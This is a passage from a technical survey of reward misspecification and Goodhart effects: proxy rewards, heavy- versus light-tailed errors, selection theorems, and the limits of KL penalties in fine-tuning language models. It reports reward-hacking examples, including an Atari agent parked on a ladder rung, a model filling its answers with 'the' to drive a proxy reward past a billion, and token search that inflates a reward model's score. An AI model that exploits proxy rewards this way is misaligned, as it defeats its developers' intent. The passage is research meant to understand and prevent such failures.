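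Because the bound uses the greatest attainability, a single cell that the agent can nearly always reach brings it down to a few bits. But the true reward has to be the same throughout the cell. "The grid runs as it did last year" is reachable, since the present staff manage it, but it fails this requirement because the grid could run as before while the agent ruins something else. So a designer has to describe a category that is broad, reachable and acceptable in every detail. Even then, a low bound would only mean that the theorem no longer rules out a safe proxy.

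### Whether preferences generalize

The assumption that outcomes, or cells, have independent rewards matters most when the outcomes have something in common. Suppose instead that the true reward is a weighted sum of 1,000 known features, each between 0 and 1, with weights that add up to 1. Storing each weight in 16 bits takes 2 kilobytes and makes the proxy wrong by less than 0.01 at any outcome. By the bound on uniformly small errors, the regret is then below 0.02, regardless of how many outcomes there are or how unlikely each is to be attainable. This is far less storage than the 290 gigabytes needed under the independence assumption, though the hard part is finding features that capture what people want.

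*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound for a related case, a linear bandit, in which the rewards of all the agent's actions depend on one shared set of unknown parameters. Each unit of expected reward requires at least two nats (2.9 bits) of information about the parameters. The bound has no multiplier for contingencies, but a lower bound can't show that this much information is enough.

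Aouad and colleagues provide some evidence about learned preferences, using a model that also has independent rewards, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each possible answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, which corresponds to attainability. They prove that M comparisons can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). The number of comparisons needed for a given gain is therefore again inversely proportional to p. A gain of 3σ takes at least about 45/p comparisons, which is 45 million if p is one in a million.

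They tested the formula with a large reward model standing in for human judges. Smaller models learned from 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons and then chose among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The smallest model's best true reward followed the predicted curve, the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.992. Plain log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while growth in proportion to M fitted badly, at 0.571. They conclude that optimizing a reward is much like choosing among independent random draws.

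This supports the slow growth that their model predicts, but it is also evidence that the rewards of different answers are not strictly independent. If they were, comparisons on other prompts would have taught the models nothing about the new test prompts. Learned preferences do generalize, at least among ordinary answers sampled from a language model. The experiment doesn't test whether they generalize to the outcomes a far more capable agent could reach.

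Also, in their model, the base policy and an agent that maximizes a meaningless score both earn the average reward, so maximizing that score does no harm relative to the base policy. The harm result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by contrast, depends on the assumption that the world as it stands is much better than a typical attainable outcome. That assumption seems right for a functioning electricity grid, but the theorem does not prove it.

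### Enough information, wrongly used

Meeting the bound doesn't make a proxy safe. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example that doesn't assume independence. An agent starts in a common state worth 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance, say 1%, of reaching a stepping stone worth −1. From there it can either stay forever or move on to a goal worth, say, 100, after which it returns to the common state.

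Always moving on earns an average of 0.97 per step. Staying on the stepping stone earns −1, the worst possible result. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it scores the stepping stone at 5. Staying there earns a proxy reward of 5 per step and moving on earns about 1.03, so the agent stays.

A standard way of learning rewards can produce this kind of error. People choose the stepping stone because of where it leads, but the method assumes that their choices reflect immediate reward. Given unlimited data on choices between single steps, the learned reward equals each state's long-run value, up to a constant. In the example, maximizing this learned reward gives −1 whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.01. Someone who knew the dynamics could still recover the true rewards from the learned ones, so maximizing the proxy fails even though it contains all the necessary information.

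Marklund and colleagues point to an Atari experiment from 2018 that looks similar. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward credited progress towards the key, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

### Goldilocks' law

The other main result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Goldilocks' law (described earlier), is more hopeful. With any information budget above zero, weakly optimizing some proxy can beat the uninformed baseline. A KL penalty keeps the agent close to the best uninformed policies, which are equally good in advance, and λ is the strength of the agent's optimization.

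The proof builds the proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small factor η and adding random noise. A small enough η makes the proxy's information about the true reward arbitrarily small. At λ = 0 the agent follows the uninformed baseline. As λ increases, the expected true reward initially rises at a rate of η times the variance of the true value among the tied policies.

Suppose there are two such policies, one worth 0.7 and the other 0.3, and nobody knows which is which. The baseline is 0.5 and the variance is 0.04. With η = 0.1, the expected reward at first rises by 0.004 for each unit of λ. Even unlimited optimization adds less than 0.005, because the noise hides most of the signal.

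A designer can't follow this construction because it starts from the true reward. The theorem doesn't give a value for λ or a minimum gain. It also assumes the errors average zero and are independent of the true reward. A proxy that consistently gives too much reward to stepping stones doesn't meet these conditions, so the theorem doesn't show that weakly optimizing it would help.

Aouad and colleagues come closer to a practical rule. In their model, the KL budget should grow in line with ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is what they call a stylized measure of how far preference data carries over between prompts. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify a budget about 2.3 nats larger. A smaller budget misses improvements that the data could support, and a larger one risks overoptimizing the proxy. Because they don't estimate p, the rule can be used to adjust a budget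 that already works, but not to choose the initial one.

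## Selecting on a noisy measure: light and heavy tails

Cross and colleagues put the errors in their proxies exactly where they would do the most damage. Many measures go wrong more haphazardly, as when a referee happens to like a proposal's topic. The simplest model of this writes the proxy score U as

U = V + X,

where V is an option's true value and X is the error. Suppose the department has a large pool of research proposals and funds only those with a very high referee score. How good the funded proposals are, on average, depends mainly on how often very large errors occur.

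The measure can be deterministic. A learned reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, and X then describes how often errors of each size occur among options drawn from the pool, so the same measure can have a different distribution of errors in a different pool.

### How quickly extremes become rare

The tail of X is the probability that X exceeds x, for large x. In a light-tailed distribution, this probability falls at least exponentially fast. In a heavy-tailed one, it falls more slowly than any exponential, so its product with e^(sx) grows without limit for every positive s.

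*Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) compares 10,000 draws from a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, with 10,000 from a heavy-tailed Lomax distribution. The normal draws span a range of less than 10, while the Lomax draws include values of around 400.

Light and heavy tails also differ in how a sum of two draws becomes large. If two strangers' heights add up to four metres, both are probably very tall, but if their savings add up to 100 million, one of them probably has nearly all of it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses a precise version of the second pattern. A distribution is subexponential if, for large x, the sum of two independent draws is about twice as likely to exceed x as a single draw is. The factor is two because either draw can be the large one. This condition is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed.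 Lognormal distributions meet it, and so do power laws, whose tails fall like a power of x such as 1/x³. The exponential distribution is not subexponential, because at rate 1 the factor is 1 + x, which keeps growing.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use "sub-exponential" for tails that fall at least as fast as an exponential. The term often means nearly the opposite, tails that fall more slowly than an exponential. They grade tails by a number θ, where the probability of exceeding x falls roughly like e to the power −x^θ. A normal distribution has θ = 2, an exponential has θ = 1, and distributions with θ below 1 are heavy-tailed. The largest of n draws grows like (ln n) to the power 1/θ. For a million draws, that is about 3.7 at θ = 2, 14 at θ = 1 and 190 at θ = 0.5, in units of the distribution's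 scale. Power laws have heavier tails than these distributions at any θ above 0.

### Three kinds of error

Suppose V is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error is independent of V. The table gives the average V of proposals with a given score for three kinds of error. The first has the same distribution as V. The second is exponential with rate r = 1, so it exceeds x with probability e^(−x). The third follows a power law and exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1.

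| Proxy score | Average V, normal error | Average V, exponential error | Average V, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

With normal error of the same variance as V, the average V at a score of t is t/2, which grows without limit as t increases. With exponential error, the average levels off at r. With power-law error, it rises for a while and then falls back toward 0, the average of V in the whole pool.

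A proposal with a score of 10 could have an error of 10 and V = 0, or an error of 9 and V = 1. If the error is normal, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the score is strong evidence for a higher V, and the evidence gets stronger as the score rises. If the error is exponential with rate 1, the smaller error is 2.7 times as likely at any score. For a general rate r, the score reweights each possible value v of V by e^(rv), however high the score is, which shifts the normal curve for V up by exactly r. If the error follows the power law, the smaller error is 1.5 times as likely at a score of 10 but only 1.04 times as likely at a score of 100, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence about V.

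The rate r is 1 divided by the error's standard deviation. With exponential error, V could rise to 10 if the standard deviation were 0.1, but only to 0.1 if it were 10.

Even in the normal case, a proposal with a score of 10 is worth only 5 on average, although the errors average zero over the pool. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) cites a 2006 result of Smith and Winkler for this effect, often called the optimizer's curse, in which selection makes the chosen options look better than they are even if no individual estimate is biased. The department can correct for normal error by halving every score, which keeps the same ranking, but under power-law error the ranking itself is wrong, because a proposal that scores 4 is a much better bet than one that scores 100.

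A designer who checked the measure on ordinary proposals would not foresee this. The correlation between score and true value V is 0.71 with normal or exponential error and 0.76 with power-law error, which has a slightly smaller variance. But if the department keeps only the top proposal in a million, V averages about 3.5 with normal error, 1.0 with exponential error and 0.03 with power-law error.

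### The two theorems

Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of the first and third cases, assuming that X and V are independent and that V has a finite mean. Both results describe what happens to the average V of options with U at or above a threshold t as t grows.

Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. If X is subexponential and V has a much lighter tail than X, the average V in the selected group tends to the average V in the whole pool. "Much lighter" means that for some p > 1, t^p · P(V > t) becomes negligible compared with P(X > t) as t grows.

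Theorem 6 covers very light-tailed error, where the probability that X exceeds t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the probability that it exceeds t as t grows. If V also has no upper limit, the average V grows without limit.

Exponential error is not subexponential, so Theorem 5 doesn't apply. Theorem 6 doesn't apply either, because the exponential tail shrinks by the same factor e^(−r) with each unit increase in the error. The outcome then depends on the distribution of V. If V is standard normal, the average of V approaches r as the score rises. If V is exponential with the same rate as the error, every split of a score t between V and X is equally likely, so V averages t/2, which grows without bound.

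The condition with the power p matters. Suppose the probability that V exceeds x is 1/x^3.5 and the probability that X exceeds x is 1/x³, so the error has the slightly heavier tail. Among options that score above 10,000, the error accounts for the high score in 99% of cases. In the remaining 1%, V is about 14,000 on average. These rare large values raise the average V across all the selected options to about 140, and this average keeps growing with the threshold. It returns to its starting level only if V's exponent is larger than X's by more than one.

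El-Mhamdi and Hoang also study a true value and an error that both follow power laws. If the true value has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and true value among the top scorers tends to 1. They state that the correlation turns negative if the error has the heavier tail. However, a constant in their formula that is supposed to be positive becomes negative when the exponents differ by less than one, so the correlation stays positive in the example above.

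Kwa and colleagues checked the limits with a simulation. They gave V a standard deviation of 2 and, for most error distributions, X a standard deviation of 1. They drew up to 65,536 options, kept the one with the highest U, and repeated this 100 times. With normal error, V rose steadily with the number of options. With lognormal error or errors from Student's t-distribution, V usually peaked between 100 and 1,000 options and then declined. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, V never rose significantly above zero.

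### No gain is the worst case for independent error

Kwa and colleagues call the outcome of Theorem 5 catastrophic, though V only returns to its starting average. A commenter on *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?*, a post about these theorems, objected that "catastrophic" should mean an outcome much worse than average.

If the error is independent of V, selecting on the score can't make the average V of the selected options lower than that of the pool, though it may not raise it. Raising an option's V while holding its error fixed raises its score, so its chance of selection can't fall. Since the errors are equally common at every level of V, better options are at least as likely to be selected as worse ones, and the average V of the selected options is at least the pool's. This holds for any distribution of errors and any rule under which a higher score never lowers an option's chance of selection.

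Selecting too hard can still lose most of what milder selection gained. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain the loss with a model that adds a power-law error to a true value between 0 and 1. Suppose the threshold is 3 and the error's tail falls like 1/x^2.5. An option with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 3 to pass, and errors above 3 average 5, so the options of this kind that pass score 5 on average. An option with a true value of 1 needs an error of only 2, and those that pass score 4.3 on average. The worthless options that pass therefore outscore the perfect ones on average, and raising the threshold removes more of the good ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers can get as low as about −0.5 even if the typical error is tiny.

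Their rule of thumb is that keeping a smaller fraction of the pool than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true value in the whole pool. This limit is about half the pool at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures depend on the distributions, and the rule leaves out constant factors. If V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, at a correlation of 0.9 the average V keeps improving until the department keeps only the top 14%, and stricter selection after that doesn't change it. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example with two power laws, the rule gives a limit of one in 256, but the decline starts at about one in four million. With normal error there is no limit.

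### When error and value are linked

Independence means that measurement errors have the same distribution for good and bad proposals. In practice, this can fail because time spent making a proposal look good leaves less time to improve it.

Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the normal case to errors that are correlated with V. If V has variance a, X has variance b and their covariance is c, then V changes on average by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) for each unit of proxy score. With a = 1, the formula gives these values.

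| Variance of the error (b) | Covariance of error and true value (c) | Change in V per unit of score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | −0.4 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −0.25 |

A trade-off between V and the error can help. In the second row, the errors are small and usually lower the scores of good options, so an option needs an especially high V to score well. In the last row, options gain large errors by giving up true value, and V falls without limit as the score rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that V varies more than the error, which rules out the last two rows. Even without that assumption, a designer would probably notice the problem early, because when V and X are jointly normal, the relation between V and the score is the same at every score. The proxy in the last row is therefore already negatively correlated with V among ordinary proposals.

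More dangerous links between V and the error show up only among the highest scores. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal, the error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and there is no error otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every level of V and the errors are light-tailed, yet the average V does not grow without limit as selection gets stronger. They give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because normal errors favour the highest V in the range that has them. The example still shows that light tails are not enough without independence.

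Selecting for high scores can be worse than picking at random if the errors in this example occur only when V is between −2 and −1. The proxy is still unbiased, and its correlation with V is 0.80, higher than in any of the three worked cases. But nearly every option that scores above 5 now has a low V and a large positive error. The average V above that threshold is about −1.3 and tends to −1 as the threshold rises, while a random pick averages 0.

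El-Mhamdi and Hoang's case of unlimited harm uses the same mechanism with heavier tails. In their construction, V is never above 0. The density of the errors falls like x^(−5) when V is 0 and like x^(−4.1) when V is −9, approaching x^(−4) as V falls further. These exponents differ only slightly, but selecting for extreme scores still favors the options whose errors have the heaviest tails, and those are the worst options.

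Majka and El-Mhamdi work out a tighter trade-off, in which V is exponentially distributed with mean 1 and large errors occur almost only when V is small. If the error's tail falls like 1/x², options that score above 100 have an average V of about 0.0001. If it falls like 1/x³, the average is about 0.000001, so at thresholds this high the lighter tail lowers the average more. If the errors were independent of V, the average would return to 1 in both cases.

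Some of these cases have different names in the two papers, because only Majka and El-Mhamdi go by where the average V ends up.

| True value and error | Average true value in the limit | Majka and El-Mhamdi's term | El-Mhamdi and Hoang's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, independent | Grows without limit | Benign | Weak |
| Normal value, exponential error, independent | Levels off at r | Weak | Weak |
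| Normal value, power-law error, independent | Returns to the starting average | Weak | Strong |
| Exponential value, large errors only when value is small | Falls to its minimum | Strong | Strong |
| Heaviest-tailed errors on the worst options | Falls without limit | Strong | Infinite |

The correlation in the first row falls toward zero even though V keeps rising. It drops from 0.71 in the whole pool to about 0.2 among the top one in a million, because their scores are all close together.

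The same issue arises when training reweights a model's answers gradually, without a cutoff. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a reward into a true part and a spurious part and finds that the effect of the spurious part depends on how it varies with the true one. In a two-point example in its appendix, training lowers the rate of truly acceptable answers, although the reward looked predictive before training.

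El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system shows. The proxy is a test that underestimates how strongly tastes drift. Across 100,000 sampled versions of the algorithm, the correlation between test score and true score was 0.8. The version with the highest test score had a true score of 986, while the best available version had a true score of 56,539. The errors looked heavy-tailed, even though the test was deterministic for any given algorithm. It's a toy model, and they don't offer it as evidence about real platforms.

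*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) goes further, arguing that for general-purpose AI under strong optimization, a regime where optimizing the proxy works against the developer's intentions "plausibly represents the default", because the conditions for milder outcomes are narrow. The conditions of Theorem 6 are narrow, but the known routes to actual harm also need particular conditions, namely errors that favour bad options at the extremes. If nobody knows how error and value are linked, the theorems allow nearly any outcome and don't make the worst one the default.

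### What measurements of tails have found

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They could observe only the total score U, not the error X, but they argue that a light-tailed U strongly suggests a light-tailed X. X could still be heavy-tailed only if V were too and the two tails cancelled out.

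They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, the units of text that language models process, and 16,000 short sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and also used the Hill estimator, which takes the ratio of each of the highest scores to the lowest score in that group and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the tail falls like 1/x^a, the estimate should settle near 1/a.

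| Reward model | Text scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Random tokens | Approximately normal |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Random tokens | Ambiguous: heavier than normal, with a Hill estimate near 0.20 for the highest scores but fluctuating elsewhere |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Text from Llama 7B-chat | Approximately normal, and the Hill estimate never settled |

A Hill estimate of 0.20 would correspond to a tail that falls like 1/x⁵, which is heavy enough for Theorem 5 if V is normal. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the result on Llama's text, since no one would start training from a model that outputs random tokens. The Hill estimate also changes if you add a constant to every score, and the zero point of a reward model is usually arbitrary, so these estimates are weak evidence for or against a heavy tail.

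Sampling can also miss rare errors, since one that occurs once in a million answers will probably not appear among 16,000 sequences. To look for rarer errors, Kwa and colleagues ran Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a search that changes tokens step by step to raise the score, for 1,000 steps on Starling. The best sequence scored 2.24, but the probability that Llama would write it was about one in 10^582. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and its average reward would be only about 0.026 higher. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead keep only the best answer in about 630,000, which would raise the average reward by almost five standard deviations if rewards are normally distributed. So the search found no way to reach extreme scores with little KL divergence, though a stronger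 search might.

They also tested heavy-tailed error in training by running a common reinforcement-learning algorithm on Pythia 1B with a proxy reward that added such an error to a reward model's score. They treated the score as the true value and based the error on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through, the answers were reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the model filled its answers with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The run included a KL penalty but no cap on rewards. They say a cap would have prevented the failure.

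The light tails in these models are puzzling because Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured true quality falling as training against a reward model continued. Quality shouldn't fall if errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and quality are linked, but they also mention that the OpenAI reward models Gao and colleagues used may have heavier tails than the open ones.

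Later work has mostly built methods for heavy tails without establishing how common they are. Zhang and colleagues test theirs on rewards that they deliberately made heavy-tailed and on attacks that change individual tokens to raise a reward model's score. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, do estimate tails from the rewards, separately for each prompt, and use the estimate to decide how aggressively to select among a model's answers. But they rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, where no tail can be heavy in the sense of Theorem 5, and use "heavy" to mean that many answers score close to the maximum. Under their model, with a heaviness of 2, about 10% of answers are within 0.01 of the top score, and with a heaviness of 0.5 only one in 10,000 is. They recommend selecting cautiously in the first case and keeping the top answer in the second. This advice is useful for choosing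 among answers, but it doesn't show how often the reward models of 2025 and 2026 make enormous errors.

### When the relation itself breaks down

The three worked cases are examples of what Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart. The errors follow the same distribution throughout, and selection favors proposals whose errors raise their scores. Someone who knows the distribution can calculate the average V at each score, as in the first table, and choose proposals at the score where it is highest. In the power-law case, that score is about 4.

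Extremal Goodhart is different because the relation between score and value changes outside the familiar range of cases. Suppose the department's scores have normal error as before, except that one proposal in a billion is strange, scoring 12 with a value of −10. Above a threshold of 6, the average V is 3.2, the same as without the strange proposals. Above a threshold of 9, the strange proposals make up 91% of those remaining, and the average is −8.7. A sample of a million proposals would probably contain no strange ones, so every test on it would show light-tailed, independent errors.

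In the formula, this is another link between X and V, so the two kinds can overlap. In practice, a heavy tail of the regular kind usually leaves signs in a large sample, because the sample already contains some large errors, but a relation that changes far from familiar cases may leave none. The Starling results are a mild illustration, since the same reward model looked normal on Llama's text and ambiguous on random tokens. Training that moves a model away from its usual text could take it into a region where the measured tail no longer applies.

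## Penalties for straying from a base policy

Training can move a model toward behavior for which nobody has measured the errors in its reward, so one precaution is to keep it from moving far. Developers who fine-tune language models usually start from a pretrained model, the base policy, and subtract a penalty from the reward for departing from it. The penalty is usually proportional to the KL divergence between the trained policy and the base policy. It gives a guarantee when the true value is bounded and the divergence is small, but it can fail completely when rare outcomes can have enormous rewards.

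### The penalty and its solution

The KL divergence of a new policy P from a base policy Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum covers every possible answer x. Each logarithm records how much likelier an answer has become, and the sum averages these logarithms over the answers that the new policy gives. The unit is the nat. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero, and no pair has less than that.

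Suppose the base policy gives a curt reply 1% of the time and the new policy does so half the time. The divergence is 0.5 × ln 50 + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6 nats. If the base policy were curt half the time and the new one 1% of the time, it would be 0.64 nats. Making a rare behaviour common therefore increases the penalty more than making a common one rare. If the new policy ever shows a behaviour that the base policy never does, the divergence is infinite.

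Penalized training maximizes

average U − β × KL(P‖Q),

where U is the proxy reward and β is the price of a nat in units of reward. The best policy is

P*(x) = Q(x) × e^(U(x)/β) / Z.

Z is the average of e^(U/β) under the base policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive P* by treating the base policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. It can also be checked directly, because the penalized objective for any policy P equals β ln Z − β × KL(P‖P*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is negative unless P is P*, so P* is the only policy that maximizes the objective.

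The same reweighting made the trains collide in the railway example, with the pressure k equal to 1/β. A high penalty per nat (β) means low pressure, but the proxy's mistakes affect the result at any β. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion models, works out the odds between two outputs. If the base policy finds them equally likely and the proxy scores the worse one 2 points higher, the worse one ends up e^(2/β) times as likely. That is 1.6 times at β = 4, 7.4 times at β = 1 and 55 times at β = 0.5. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage a proxy can do but does not correct the proxy.

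### What a small divergence guarantees

Suppose the true value V of every answer lies between 0 and 1. If the new policy's divergence from the base policy is K nats, Pinsker's inequality implies that its average V differs from the base policy's by at most √(K/2). A divergence of at most 0.02 nats therefore limits the change to 0.1. The bound applies to improvements as well as losses, and it holds for any proxy, including one with heavy-tailed errors or errors that favour the worst answers.

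The cap is nearly exact in the middle of the scale. If the base policy's answers are worth 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, reducing the share worth 1 to 40% takes a divergence of 0.0201 nats. At 2 nats, the cap reaches 1, the whole scale, so it rules nothing out.

Developers often set the penalty weight β without fixing the divergence in advance. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows how to convert β into a limit on the divergence when the proxy reward is bounded. The best policy under the penalty must score at least as well as the base policy, which has no penalty, so its penalty can't exceed its gain in proxy reward. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the divergence is therefore at most 1/β, and β = 50 keeps it within a budget of 0.02. Pinsker's inequality also limits the gain in terms of the divergence, which tightens the bound to 1/(2β²), so β = 5 is enough for the same budget.

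These results provide little information about rare events. The table gives the highest probability that an event can reach on a given budget if the new policy uses the whole budget to make that event more likely.

| Probability under the base policy | With 0.02 nats | With 1 nat | With 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6% | 36% | 100% |
| One in a million | 0.29% | 9.5% | 76% |
| One in a billion | 0.15% | 5.9% | 52% |

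The last two rows are close together because the penalty for bringing about an event depends only on the logarithm of its probability under the base policy. An event a thousand times rarer is therefore almost as easy to bring about. If answers are scored from 0 to 1, this does little harm at 0.02 nats, since a 0.29% chance of losing everything lowers the average score by about 0.003. But if a disaster is 10,000 times as bad as an ordinary answer is good, the same 0.29% chance lowers the average by 29 times the value of an ordinary answer.

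So the guarantee needs a bounded scale. A bound on the proxy matters as well, because of heavy tails.

### Why heavy tails defeat the penalty

Kwa and colleagues prove three theorems about what a small divergence can buy. The first two concern a base distribution Q of rewards.

If Q is heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any budget ε > 0, some distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from Q below ε (Theorem 1).

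Theorem 2 shows that if Q is light-tailed, bounding the divergence also bounds the mean, and the mean approaches Q's mean as the divergence goes to zero.

The proof of Theorem 1 picks a threshold t, raises the total probability of rewards above t to c/t for some constant c, and scales down the probabilities of the other rewards to compensate. This raises the mean by at least about c, because probability c/t now falls on rewards larger than t. The penalty is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose. In a heavy-tailed distribution, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty falls to zero as t grows.

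Suppose that under the base policy, rewards exceed t with probability 1/t² for t of at least 1. Their mean is 2, and rewards above t average 2t. Rewards above 1,000 occur one time in a million and average 2,000. Raising their probability to 1% gives a KL divergence from the base policy of 0.01 × ln 10,000 + 0.99 × ln 0.99, or about 0.08 nats, and adds about 20 to the mean. The table shows other ways to raise the mean by 20.

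| Threshold (t) | Probability before | Probability after | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One in a million | 1% | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | One in 100 million | 0.1% | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | One in a trillion | 0.001% | 0.00015 |
| 1,000,000,000 | One in 10¹⁸ | 0.000001% | 0.0000002 |

When rewards under the base policy are light-tailed, a large increase in average reward requires a large KL divergence from that policy. Raising the average by 20 would require at least 17 nats if rewards were exponential with a mean of 1, and 200 nats if they were normal with a standard deviation of 1.

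Theorem 3 extends the first result from reward distributions to policies. A policy chooses tokens one at a time rather than choosing a reward directly, and its divergence is averaged over those choices. Kwa and colleagues assume that each choice has a deterministic effect and that the reward depends only on the final state. Language models whose answers are scored by a reward model fit this description, because each step appends a token and the score depends only on the finished text. Under these assumptions, any reweighting of finished texts corresponds to some token-by-token policy, and the divergence per step is no larger than the divergence over whole texts. The theorem doesn't cover agents whose actions have random effects.

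Corollary 1 shows that if the true value V is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, there is a sequence of policies along which divergence from the base policy goes to zero, average proxy reward goes to infinity, and average V approaches a level no higher than the base policy's. Unlike the selection theorems of the previous section, this result does not require error and value to be independent.

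"No higher" is the right wording because V can also end up lower. Kwa and colleagues define heavy and light tails only by how often very high values occur. Suppose V is never above 0 but falls below −t with probability 1/t². V is light-tailed by their definition, but the table's arithmetic applies in reverse, and a divergence of 0.00015 nats can lower the average of V by 20. The part of Theorem 2 about the mean returning to Q's therefore also requires very low values to be rare, in which case a policy that barely diverges from Q barely lowers the average of V.

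Raising β does not fix the problem when the reward is truly heavy-tailed, because Z is then infinite at every β and no best policy exists. Real reward models give finitely many texts finite scores, so a best policy does exist for them. If the reward in the example is capped at a million, the base policy reaches the cap one time in a trillion. The weight of the capped outcome is e^(1,000,000/β) divided by a trillion, so β has to exceed about 36,000 before the best policy chooses that outcome less than half the time. At that β, an ordinary answer that scores one point more than another becomes only 0.003% more likely relative to it, so the model learns nothing useful from ordinary differences in quality.

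Zhang and colleagues tested this in training. They fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on a proxy reward and used a stronger reward model, kept out of training, as a stand-in for true value. To make the proxy heavy-tailed, they raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which doesn't change the ranking of answers. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the model moved away from the base policy, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Raising the scores to these powers also made the penalty much smaller relative to the reward (the 8th power turns a score of 3 into 6,561), which may explain part of the collapse. A penalty based on a different divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily, prevented the collapse at the same β.

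There is little other theory for the heavy-tailed case. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves regret bounds for KL-penalized learning with an imperfect model and lists heavy-tailed reward errors as future work.

### The favourable case

Suppose U = V + X, where the true value V and the error X are both light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution. According to Theorem 4, the average V of the best penalized policy then grows without limit as β goes to zero. The theorem's statement omits the condition that V and X are independent, but Kwa and colleagues say in their discussion that the theorem requires it.

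The factor e^(U/β) splits into e^(V/β) × e^(X/β), so when V and X are independent, the reweighting acts on value and error separately. At a given β, V ends up with the same distribution as if the proxy had no error. The error does harm by adding to the divergence, since the reweighting also raises X. If V and X are both standard normal under the base policy, the reweighted average of V is 1/β and the divergence is 1/β², so reaching an average V of 5 takes 25 nats, compared with 12.5 for a perfect proxy.

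Without independence, optimization can lower the average V from the start. With the earlier covariance of −1.5, the average V is −0.5/β, so it keeps falling as β is lowered to train harder.

The limit in Theorem 4 does not exist for exponential error, though the theorem should cover it because it counts as light-tailed under the definition Kwa and colleagues use. In the earlier example with exponential error of rate 1 and a standard normal V, as β falls from 2 to 1.01, the average V rises from 0.5 to 0.99 and the average error from 2 to 101. At β = 1, the factor e^(X/β) grows exactly as fast as the probability of X shrinks, so Z becomes infinite and the formula no longer gives a policy. The average V never gets past 1, the level at which it also stopped rising under selection on a high score.

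The proof in the appendix uses the reweighting at every β without showing that the weights can add up to 1. Its last step also assumes that one term in an inequality is infinite, but that term is half the limit the theorem is meant to establish. The conclusion still holds if X and V are independent and the averages of e^(sX) and e^(sV) are finite for every s, because the splitting argument above then shows that V grows without limit. Normal errors meet this condition, but exponential errors do not.

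The table shows the average V achieved with a given budget in each case, when V is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the policy uses the budget to raise the proxy as much as possible.

| Error, independent of V | With 1 nat | With 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 4.47 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Power law, above t with probability 1/t² | Tends to 0 | Tends to 0 |

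### Which policy training finds

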